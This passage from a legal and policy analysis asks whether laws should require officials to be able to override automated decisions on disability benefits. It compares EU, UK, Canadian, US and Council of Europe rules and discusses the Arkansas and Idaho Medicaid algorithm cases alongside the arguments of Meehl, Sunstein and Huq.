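The woman in the third case has a result just as wrong as in the first, and she has fewer ways to challenge it. One reason to treat her case differently is that an official has already considered it, but that official worked from the same form and may have had the system's figure on the screen.

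The rule also gives agencies a reason to add an official to the process and call the official's involvement meaningful. The claimant can't easily dispute that, because she can't see what the official did. The ICO tells organisations to record how the human took part, which would help her if she could obtain the record. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

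*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review by LOTI, London's office for technology in local government, and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that many decisions outside Article 22 are still subject to duties of human review and transparency. These duties come from wider data protection law or public sector rules. Benefit claimants often have a statutory right of appeal as well. These routes vary between services, though, and a person has to know which one applies.

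Systems that follow fixed rules may also fall outside the Act's provisions on automated decisions. Under the ICO's draft, a system that merely applies a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's payment system that accepts some types of card and rejects others, is not making a decision of its own. But a system that evaluates entitlement to a benefit through profiling counts as solely automated. A formula that turns answers about washing and dressing into hours of care falls between these two examples. The Act contains no exclusion for fixed rules, so an agency that relied on this reading would be taking a risk. The exclusion would also make little sense for disabled people, because rules written in advance tend to produce decisions that don't accommodate them.

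### The EU AI Act: a power to disregard or reverse

The AI Act regulates systems and the organisations that use them, whether or not a human makes the final decision. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to judge whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

Article 14 requires providers, usually the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and stop the system. They must also be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, explains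 that oversight measures can be built into the system or left to the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Of the texts in this group that are already law, the Act comes closest to an override requirement for public services. But the two articles only require that someone be able to override the system, so an agency whose trained staff could do so but almost never did might still comply. The affected person can't demand an override. The Act entitles them to know that a high-risk system is in use and, if its output leads to a decision that harms them, to have its role in that decision explained.

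The power to override may also conflict with the law governing the benefit, as it would in Australian aged care. In Europe, an agency could argue that its staff have the "authority" Article 26 requires, but that benefit law leaves them nothing to decide. Applicants could reply that staff who cannot change a decision have no real authority over it. The wording of the two articles does not settle which argument is right.

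The Act also has a version of the fixed-rule exclusion. To count as AI under the Act, a system must infer how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes systems that only execute rules people have written. A benefits calculator that follows a published formula would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, even if its results were harsh.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for benefits and other listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from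 Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the amendment as mainly a change of deadlines that keeps the Act's risk-based approach.

The Act as first adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they were already using comply. Someone whose care hours are set by an older system might therefore not benefit from Article 14 for years after it starts to apply.

### The draft European standard on human oversight

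Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A high-risk system that conforms to a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A standard counts as harmonised here once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal. Companies can comply in other ways, but most will probably use the standards, so the content of the standards will affect what overseers can do in practice.

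The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. The project entry at ISS, Serbia's standards institute, shows that the committee first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document, which it later split. The first part, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is now a draft on logging alone, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a second part on transparency. Guides from before the split, such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, therefore refer readers to part 1 for human oversight.

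Human oversight is now the subject of prEN 18229-3, part 3 of the AI trustworthiness framework. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. It has no legal effect while it remains a draft. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British notice of the same document, says it covers all sectors and is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. That means developers more than the agencies that buy from them.

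DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists separate clauses for "Disregard", "Override" and "Reverse" in its table of contents. The separation is useful because the AI Act uses the three verbs without defining them. In ordinary usage, an official disregards a figure of 14 hours by deciding without it, overrides it by entering 25 instead, and reverses it by undoing a decision that has already taken effect. A system could support one of these actions without the others. For example, if staff must accept a figure before they can continue, they can't disregard it, even if they can override or reverse it later.

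The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. An alert would probably not help the woman with multiple sclerosis, because it depends on the system detecting something unusual, and many people who give the same answers as she did need only 14 hours.

Other clauses cover testing for automation bias, overloaded overseers and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has its own clauses on the competence and independence of reviewers. No heading refers to disability, accessibility or accommodation.

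An international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on the same subject. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a comment period that ended in February 2026.

### Canada: more human involvement where the impact is higher

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids the problem with "solely". The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision at any stage, even when an officer makes the final decision. The directive's definition also includes rule-based systems. A Canadian department would still have duties in the third British example, where an official with full authority agrees with the system.

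The extent of those duties depends on a questionnaire about the system, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Weighted answers produce a score that places the project on one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Clause 6.3.11 of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its April 2023 version, requires departments to ensure that a system allows human intervention "when appropriate", as an appendix prescribes for each level. In that version, a system at level 1 or 2 could decide without direct human involvement, but at levels 3 and 4 a human had to make the final decision.

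Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, impact levels depend on how reversible the effects are and how long they last. This makes sense for most services, but it may underestimate the effect on some disabled people. An agency can raise someone's care hours at any time, so a low allocation looks reversible. But for a person who cannot turn over in bed, a few weeks without enough help can cause a pressure sore or lead to a move into a nursing home. Because one score covers the whole project, it can also reflect the effect on most applicants and miss a much worse effect on a few.

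The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists improvements to transparency, senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring. The directive binds federal departments as policy rather than statute, and it does not apply to the provinces, which run most of Canada's health and social care.

### The United States and New York

The main text for US federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects, for example on access to government services. A system can still count as high-impact if an official signs off on its decisions. The memorandum excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules.

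Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices or stop using the system. They must arrange suitable human oversight, and they must give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal negative effects "when appropriate". An existing appeals process can be enough. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system, for example if following it would seriously impede critical operations.

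This is an instruction to agencies, and an individual normally can't sue to enforce it. It covers federal disability benefits but not the state agencies that run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme that pays for much of disabled Americans' home care.

New York's legislature went further in 2024 with the LOADinG Act. As passed, the bill prohibited state agencies from using an automated system to deliver public assistance benefits without continuing "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits and have authority to approve, deny or modify any decision the system made or recommended. Agencies also had to test their systems for discrimination, including on the basis of disability, and stop using any that produced biased outcomes.

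The governor signed the bill in December 2024, but amendments in early 2025 narrowed the law towards an inventory of the state's AI systems and rules about employment. The 2024 wording is useful to anyone drafting an override requirement, but claimants in New York may not be able to rely on it today.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from the Council's member states. It binds only countries that have ratified it.

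The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires countries to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights, and to give people enough information to contest decisions. Where a system significantly affects human rights, countries must also provide effective procedural safeguards for the people concerned. The convention's explanatory report lists human review, before or after the decision, as an example. A government could therefore comply without giving any official the power to override decisions, provided that its other safeguards worked.

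### The texts compared

| Text | Decisions it covers | Human role, and when | Who starts it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Review afterwards; for public bodies, as national law provides | Affected person | Binding |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Solely automated, with significant effects | Review afterwards, with power to change the result | Affected person | Binding; guidance in draft |
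| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Those using high-risk AI, even if a human decides | Overseer able to disregard, override or reverse, before or after | Agency's overseer | Law, but not applicable until December 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Those using AI, in any sector | Functions to disregard, override and reverse | Agency's overseer | Draft; voluntary |
| Canada's directive | Any that a system makes or supports | Final decision by a human at higher impact levels (2023 text) | Department | Binding on federal departments |
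| US memorandum M-25-21 | Those with high-impact AI as a principal basis | Oversight during use; review and appeal afterwards | Agency; affected person | Binding on federal agencies, with waivers |
| New York's 2024 bill | Public assistance and others with a material effect | Continuing review, with power to approve, deny or modify | Agency | Narrowed in 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | Those where AI significantly affects human rights | Safeguards of the country's choice | Depends on national law | Binds ratifying states once in force |

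The texts in the table describe who should look at a decision and what powers they need, but not when someone should override a result that follows the rules correctly. The table has no column for these grounds because it would be almost empty. Germany's Social Code comes closest, since it specifies which facts the authority should consider. The Australian Ombudsman's proposal, a power to act when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests, would be more specific than anything in the table.

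### Where disability appears

The Council of Europe's convention addresses disabled people most directly. Article 18 requires countries to take due account of their specific needs and vulnerabilities. The article applies to everything the treaty covers, including the procedural safeguards, but countries decide what taking due account involves.

The AI Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to disability to distort their behaviour in harmful ways, and it requires providers of high-risk systems to meet EU accessibility rules. Articles 14 and 26, which require human oversight of high-risk systems, do not mention disability. An official could therefore have all the powers in Article 14 but no instruction to use them when a general rule fails a disabled person.

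Article 22, the UK articles that replaced it, and the ICO's two draft chapters on the test and the safeguards do not mention disability. The ICO chapters do call for "clear and accessible" information and advise organisations to consider people's "characteristics and needs" when deciding how to let them make representations. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which compares existing and proposed wording, includes a duty to publish impact assessments in an accessible format. Canada's detailed provisions on disability and AI are in the separate, voluntary standard from the committee that Treviranus chaired. The US memorandum's paragraph on human review and appeals does not mention disability, but New York's 2024 bill included disability among the grounds of discrimination to test for.

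Most of these references concern access or discrimination. An accessible decision letter lets a blind applicant read that she has been granted 14 hours, but no provision on human involvement requires a reviewer to consider whether she needs an accommodation.

A duty to accommodate usually exists in other legislation. In the UK, for example, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, even when a computer makes the decision. But a reviewer who follows only the data protection guidance would check the data, the factors the system used and any new evidence, and might never ask whether the applicant needed an adjustment.

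## The case for requiring a power to override

The duty to accommodate is also the basis of the strongest argument for an override. The argument has three premises:

1. Public bodies must adjust general rules for individual disabled people when the rules would otherwise disadvantage them.
2. No fixed set of questions or data contains every fact that might call for an adjustment.
3. An adjustment therefore needs someone who can hear the missing facts and has the authority to act on them.

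If these claims are true, a public body that lets nobody change a system's result will sometimes fail in its duty, and the law should require it to give someone that power. An agency could still automate most of its work, provided that someone could step in when a case did not fit.

### The duty to adjust general rules

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which most countries have ratified, defines reasonable accommodation as the changes a disabled person needs "in a particular case", so long as they don't impose a disproportionate burden. It counts a refusal to provide them as discrimination. The United States has not ratified the convention, but its Americans with Disabilities Act requires state and local governments to make reasonable modifications to their policies unless the modifications would fundamentally alter the service. The UK's duty to make reasonable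 adjustments applies when a rule or practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. Canadian human rights law requires accommodation up to the point of "undue hardship".

Canada's Supreme Court applied this duty to a fixed rule in 1999. British Columbia had refused a driving licence to Terry Grismer, a truck driver who had lost part of his field of vision after a stroke, because it gave no licences to anyone with his condition. The court ruled that he had a right to an individual assessment, but did not decide that he could drive safely. Similarly, an override requirement would guarantee a decision-maker who could reach a different result, but would not guarantee that result.

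The duty to accommodate disabled people still applies when a public body uses software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, which covers state and local governments as employers, gives the example of a city whose online interview program does not work with a blind applicant's screen reader. The city must provide an accessible version or another accommodation, unless this would cause undue hardship.

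Administrative law in Britain, Australia and Canada has an older rule that protects everyone. An official given discretion by the legislature may not "fetter" it by applying a fixed policy in every case. In a leading British case from 1970, a ministry had refused British Oxygen a grant for gas cylinders because its policy excluded items that cost less than £25 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy, but only because the ministry remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An official who always applies an algorithm's result, whatever the applicant says, does not meet that condition.

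The rule against fettering discretion applies only if the official has discretion, and Australia's aged care delegates have none. The UK's Equality Act also exempts some actions that another statute requires. A disabled person is therefore least likely to win in court when a statute makes the formula binding, which is why supporters of an override want legislation.

The duty to accommodate may also not extend to the amount of a benefit. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the US Supreme Court let Tennessee limit Medicaid hospital cover to 14 days a year, although about 27 per cent of disabled Medicaid hospital patients needed longer, compared with about 8 per cent of others. The court reasoned that everyone had the same 14 days and that Medicaid did not promise care tailored to each person's needs. Under that reasoning, the woman with multiple sclerosis would have a better claim to a second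 visit on a bad day than to 11 more hours of care. The second visit might be enough, because new answers could lead the system to award 25 hours. If the formula still produced 14, she would need an official with the power to change the result, and disability law alone might not provide one.

### The broken leg

The best-known example of a relevant fact that a model leaves out comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared statistical predictions with expert judgement in a 1954 book. He imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. The formula may be very accurate, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction.

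The broken leg is decisive, but it is too rare for the formula's designer to have included it. The designer could add broken legs, but the professor might instead have flu or a visitor from abroad. Machledt and Edwards (2023) make the same point about public benefits in *Principles for Fairer, More Responsive Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a paper from the National Health Law Program, a US advocacy group. They argue that standardisation by definition misses at least some cases, because a tool that missed none would have to list every person's circumstances.

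An agency should still add a question once it learns that a fact matters, and a question about bad days would help many people with fluctuating conditions. But each added question makes the form longer for everyone, and the rarer a fact is, the fewer past cases there are for estimating how much weight to give it. A free-text box helps only if the system or an official takes account of what people write in it. Software may eventually do this well, and Quinn thinks that AI tailored to individuals might improve accommodation.

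Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle, and perhaps never will be. For example, an official may have to decide whether it is acceptable for a man to go to bed at six because his carer's shift ends then. But they also think human and machine decision-making fit together badly, so they don't conclude that adding a human is simple.

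Meehl's example shows that a good formula can be wrong in a way that a person can see, but not how often this happens. Meehl thought that experts found exceptions far too readily. The example is also unusually clear, because nobody disputes a plaster cast or what it means for a trip to the cinema. The woman's bad days are missing from the form and plainly relevant, but an official would have to judge how many hours they justify.

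### Arkansas and Idaho

Two US states used algorithms to set the amount of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, and both ended up in court. In Arkansas, registered nurses had used their professional judgement to decide how many hours each person received, until the state replaced that judgement in January 2016 with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). It sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Each group had a fixed number of hours, which nurses had no discretion to change.

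Almost half the people in the programme had their services reduced, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). Seven of them sued the state in 2017. They had been receiving 40 to 56 hours of care a week and lost 43 per cent on average, Legal Aid of Arkansas reported in *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017). Legal Aid, which represented them, said that they had gone without meals and sat in their own waste, and that people whose conditions had not improved were facing big cuts.

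The algorithm was only one cause. In the same month the state merged two care programmes, one of which had allowed up to 56 hours a week. Under the new system most people could get fewer than 40 hours, so someone who had been on 56 would lose more than a quarter of their care unless they met special criteria. A nurse with discretion only below that limit could not have prevented this loss.

Some of the cuts were mistakes. Machledt and Edwards report that coding errors put people with cerebral palsy or diabetes into groups with lower needs. A nurse who knew the patient might have seen that the hours were wrong without understanding the code, but could not have corrected them.

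Idaho's system for adults with developmental disabilities set a yearly budget instead of weekly hours. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described it in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), an assessor visited the person, filled in a form of about six pages and copied the answers into a computer. For help with using the toilet, for example, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support", and the software, rather than the assessor, assigned a dollar amount to each. One woman's calculation began with a standard figure of $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach her budget.

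The state had built this tool from 3,512 people's records, but its statistical software could use only 733 of them. One official estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to up to 10 per cent of participants, and another estimated that about 15 per cent might need larger budgets. In a programme of some 3,600 people, those shares are roughly 360 and 540 people. The state answered that the average participant spent less than their budget. Judge B. Lynn Winmill replied that "averages do not negate specifics". The same idea is central to the Canadian standard's concept of statistical discrimination.

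Idaho officials could once reconsider the tool's figure, and they raised 62 per cent of the budgets they looked at. This shows that officials used their power to depart from the tool, but the state then abolished that power. Like the Australian review figures, the 62 per cent is not an error rate if mainly people with low budgets asked for reconsideration.

The remaining options were much weaker. One of two programme managers could increase a budget if the person's "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase, and the department did not tell people why it had turned them down. There was also an "exception review", which about a third of participants could not use. A hearing officer could uphold a refusal of services or send it back, but could not change the budget or approve the services. Disability organisations in Australia expect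 the tribunal that hears NDIS appeals to have much the same limits.

### What the courts held

The central issue in the Idaho case was due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's property, including Medicaid benefits. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order barring Idaho from cutting budgets without proper notice, which had to include reasons (Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) summarises the ruling). In 2016 Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits.

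Winmill gave the state 90 days to produce four plans for improving the tool and testing it regularly, defining "health and safety" in writing, letting people use the relevant assessment records as evidence in an appeal, and making sure that each person had a suitable representative. Almost 39 per cent had no legal guardian or conservator. When a lawyer asked what the department did for people who had nobody willing to file an appeal for them, a manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

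The plaintiffs did less well under disability law. Winmill rejected their claim that the budget limits were discriminatory on their face. He also refused to rule that every cut made for budgetary reasons would unlawfully put them at risk of institutional care, since that risk depended on each person's circumstances. The parties later settled, and Idaho agreed to develop a new model, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The court's earlier order against the cuts had restored about $30 million a year.

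In Arkansas, a federal court ruled in 2016 that the notices people had received did not properly explain the cuts. The seven plaintiffs won a broader ruling in state court in May 2018, but on a narrow ground. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the judge found that the state had adopted the rule without telling the public about the nature and significance of the new method, known as RUGs. He barred the state from using RUGs until it had adopted the rule properly. Arkansas could therefore bring back the same algorithm after giving proper notice, and it tried to do so within days through an emergency rule. The judge held the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court reversed that finding in 2019 because the emergency rule had not broken the express terms of his order (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*,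 2019). By then Arkansas had moved to a different tool that also used an algorithm.

Legal Aid argued in 2018 that the state could go back to nurses' discretion. But a federal Medicaid official wrote that his agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Legal Aid's lead lawyer, Kevin De Liban, replied that federal rules did not require an algorithm, and that before 2016 nurses in Arkansas had used an electronic assessment tool and still decided the hours themselves. Meanwhile, the state said it had no lawful way to assess anyone, and by June 2018, 870 applications and 1,360 annual assessments were waiting. If nurses had been able to override RUGs from the start, the seven plaintiffs might have kept their care without halting the whole system. However, a power meant for exceptions would have been a poor remedy for cuts to almost half the programme.

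None of these rulings creates a right to an override. The Idaho decision comes closest, because Winmill reasoned that a tool that will inevitably make errors needs a robust way to correct them. His order for written standards suggests that an undefined power to override would not be enough.

### Accountability, dignity and a right to a human decision

An official who cannot change a result can at best explain how the system produced it. De Liban said that the leaders of the Arkansas department did not understand RUGs well enough to do even that. If an official has the power to override, the person affected can ask why the official let the result stand. A minister may answer for the formula in general, but this is little use to someone who accepts the formula and objects to its result in her case.

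The argument from dignity concerns how the state treats people, whatever the outcome. Louella Jones, one of the plaintiffs Legal Aid of Arkansas represented, said she wanted "the chance to explain" how the algorithm had affected her. An agency could let her explain to someone with no power to override the decision, but that would waste her time. The argument may not apply to everyone, since some people would rather tick a box about using the toilet than discuss it with a stranger.

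Yuval Shany, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023) that a right to a human decision is well on its way to becoming a human right in international law. He traces it to a French law of 1978 and finds versions of it in Chinese law, some US state laws and an African Union treaty. Shany says governments and lawmakers usually justify new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. For this right, the moral concerns include arbitrariness, lack of accountability and people's inability to take part in decisions about themselves. Lawmakers have also objected that algorithms lack empathy and replace people with their "data shadows". Shany finds that lawmakers have tended not to cite political support across countries, but he expects this to change as more countries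 adopt the right.

Shany acknowledges that the content of the right is still unsettled. Depending on the text, it can be a ban on some automated decisions, a right to opt out of them, or a right to appeal. *The right to human decision* (2026) reads many governments' guidelines as calling for human reviewers with final authority over important decisions. That authority is close to a power to override. A right that specifies only who decides could still leave the woman with multiple sclerosis on 14 hours.

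Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, focuses more on how a decision-maker reasons. He describes individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can provide this. If he is right, a longer form would not provide it, because a model with every relevant fact about the woman would still treat her as one of the people who share those facts. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, raises a similar objection to courts' use of predictive algorithms, whose authority comes from patterns in whole populations.

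It seems largely true that an experienced assessor also generalises from the people she has met, but she can also ask a question that nobody planned and decide what to make of the answer. In any case, the argument from the duty to accommodate needs only a more modest claim than Binns's, that the data are sometimes incomplete.

Binns also warns that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that some people may get more human judgement than others. If one assessor asks about bad days and another does not, two people with the same condition will receive different numbers of hours.

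### Would written exceptions be enough?

An agency could avoid some of that inconsistency by writing exceptions into the rules. Everyone could read them, the system could apply them automatically, and nobody would have to persuade an official. Arkansas did this when it allowed more hours to people who relied on breathing machines or intravenous feeding.

A list of exceptions covers only the cases its drafters foresaw. The woman with multiple sclerosis uses neither machine, so the Arkansas exceptions would not have helped her. An exception for fluctuating conditions would have, and an agency that knows about the problem should write one. But that exception might not cover a man whose epilepsy is under control except in the weeks after a change of medication, if its drafters had only daily changes in mind.

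The drafters could add a general exception for anyone whose needs the standard result does not meet. Whoever decided whether an applicant qualified would in effect have a power to override, with a stated ground for using it. Idaho's "health and safety" test was such an exception, and it worked badly because nobody had defined it. Winmill expected written standards to make hearings quicker as well as fairer.

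Written exceptions are better for problems an agency already knows about, and officials need a power to override for the rest. Machledt and Edwards recommend both manual overrides and a well-publicised exceptions process, and say that a binding result from an assessment tool "should raise red flags". They also want agencies to record the cases that didn't fit the system and use them when revising it. If officials keep overriding a tool for the same reason, the agency can turn that reason into a rule.

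### A power that officials may not use

A more serious objection is that officials who are given a power to accommodate may not use it. The reviewers at Revenue NSW had authority that they did not properly use, and officials who set care hours may fear exceeding a budget. Nurses and officials in Arkansas and Idaho did exercise their own judgement while they were allowed to, which is a little more encouraging, but this does not show that they helped the people with the greatest need.

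The Australian Ombudsman recommended giving delegates the power to substitute their own decision. A statute could also require them to consider using that power whenever the applicant or the file points to a disability-related fact that the system left out, and to give written reasons if they decide not to use it. An official who ignored the woman's bad days would then have broken the law, and one who considered them but still decided on 14 hours would have to explain why.

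A duty to consider can still become a formality, so an override should not be the only safeguard. But this objection is a weak reason to do without one, because a conscientious assessor who sees that 14 hours is too little cannot help if nobody has the legal power to change it.

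## The case for limiting overrides

Most people who want to limit overrides accept that a formula will sometimes fail a disabled person. They worry that officials who can correct its mistakes will also replace right decisions with wrong ones. They add that officials treat similar people differently, and that extra hours of care for one person may have to come out of someone else's. They would rather improve the formula and allow few exceptions to it.

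### Noise in official decisions

Two officials who read the same file can reach different decisions. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and former White House official, calls such unwanted differences "noise" in *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) and describes three sources of it. Some judges are stricter than others overall. Judges also differ in which conditions they are strict about, so one may doubt claims of depression but readily accept chronic pain, while another does the reverse. And the same judge may be harsher when tired. If assessors could override the system, the woman with multiple sclerosis would depend on getting one who took fluctuating symptoms seriously.

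Decisions about US disability benefits can differ widely between judges. When the Social Security Administration refuses someone benefits, the person can eventually take the case to one of about 1,500 administrative law judges. *Social Security Disability* (2017), by the federal audit office GAO, compared these judges' decisions from 2007 to 2015, allowing for differences in claimants' impairments, ages and other circumstances. It found that the success rate for a typical claim could differ by as much as 46 percentage points between a judge near the top of the range for generosity and one near the bottom.

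If two such judges decided the same 100 claims, they would disagree on at least 46. If each claim has one right answer, at least one judge would be wrong 23 times or more. The comparison does not show which judges were wrong, and some of the gap may reflect details of the cases that the statistics did not capture.

Sunstein argues that an algorithm gives the same answer every time, although he accepts that it may be biased or make big mistakes. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2019) describes AI tools that the Social Security Administration was already using in disability cases. But an agency can also reduce noise without removing discretion. The gap between judges narrowed by five points over the period GAO studied, and officials credited quality checks and training. The checks cost at least $11 million in 2016, and the agency cut back two of the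 five types that year because it needed the staff to speed up decisions.

### Formulas against experts

Noise would matter less if experts were more accurate on average than algorithms, but for many prediction tasks they are not. The Blog of the APA's *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), the text of a lecture by Sunstein, relies mainly on a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of American judges' pretrial release decisions. The study's algorithm, which used the same data as the judges, could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail rates by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

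The judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and police rearrested 62.7 per cent of those released. The judges released them mainly because they gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to the defendant's history. In another study, which Sunstein cites in Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not*, only 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm.

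Bail decisions suit an algorithm because they involve predicting an event, and anyone can check later whether it happened. There is no similar way to check whether the woman with multiple sclerosis needed 25 hours of care. A model trained to predict how much care people used would repeat past shortages, because people who were granted too little care also used too little.

In his lecture on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein also accepts that algorithms do better across large populations but cannot predict with certainty what will happen in an individual case. He thinks some people may do better than an algorithm when they have local knowledge that it lacks. An assessor who has seen the woman on a bad day has such knowledge.

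In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) propose judging a digital system by whether it works better than the human process it replaces, not by whether it is perfect. For disability services, the comparison should also include a formula that officials can occasionally override.

### Prejudice

A uniform rule can protect people whom officials tend to disbelieve. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which worked rather like a simple algorithm, were no longer binding. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found racial disparities grew too. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) treats this as a warning about adding human judgement to a formula.

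Disabled people have reason to take the warning seriously, because someone who uses a wheelchair may find it easier to convince an assessor than someone with pain or fatigue. With a formula, both at least answer the same questions. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, acknowledges that algorithms can also perpetuate discrimination, for example when their data come from discriminatory decisions. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, replies that an agency can correct bias in a tool centrally but cannot quickly change the habits of every official.

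The sentencing example is only loosely comparable to most override proposals, because it gave judges more discretion in every case. Allowing officials to depart from an automated result only for a stated, disability-related reason would leave less room for prejudice. Some would remain, because officials would still have to decide whose account to believe.

### A right to a well-calibrated decision

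Huq tests his argument on the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she could not get federal housing assistance. The error emerged only because one person took the trouble to look into it, which seems to support giving everyone in her position a right to a human decision.

Huq opposes a right to human review because people with weak claims would use it too. Reviewers could not always tell their accounts from true ones, and would grant some of them benefits that could have gone to people in greater need. Wealth, knowledge and social class would also influence who asked for a review. Reviewers would make mistakes of their own, and he cites several studies in which officials' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

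Huq adds that a human reviewer often has nothing to decide, because benefit law tends to specify a closed list of relevant facts, and facts outside that list do not affect the result. If the list or the data leave out something important, he argues, the agency should correct the tool for everyone instead of making exceptions for the people who complain. He also does not accept that dignity requires a human decision, since it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine one's weaknesses.

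Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. He says more work is needed to define what due process, privacy and equality would require. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

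*When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a shorter version of the argument published in Psyche, recommends enforcing the right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman rather than individual lawsuits. Its example is MiDAS, which Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment claims. MiDAS labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent by 2015, and about 85 per cent of these accusations were false. When staff worked with the system, about 44 per cent were false. This counts against the claim that human review usually adds errors, although the staff may have handled different kinds of claims. But an error rate of 44 per cent supports the view that review is no substitute for fixing or stopping a bad system.

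A calibrated system can still fail to accommodate someone. In statistics, a system is calibrated if its estimates are right on average for the people who receive them. For example, 1,200 people might give the same answers as the woman with multiple sclerosis. If 1,100 of them need 13 hours of care a week and the other 100, who have fluctuating conditions, need 25, the average is 14. A system that gives everyone 14 hours is therefore calibrated, although it leaves 100 people 11 hours short.

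Huq's right is broader than statistical calibration, and an audit that looked separately at people with fluctuating conditions would find the gap. The agency could then add a question to the form, which would help all 100 people, including those who had never complained. Audits are therefore a better remedy than overrides for inequitable decisions, but a poor remedy for unaccommodating ones, because the woman would be short of care during the audit and there might never be enough cases of a rare condition to study.

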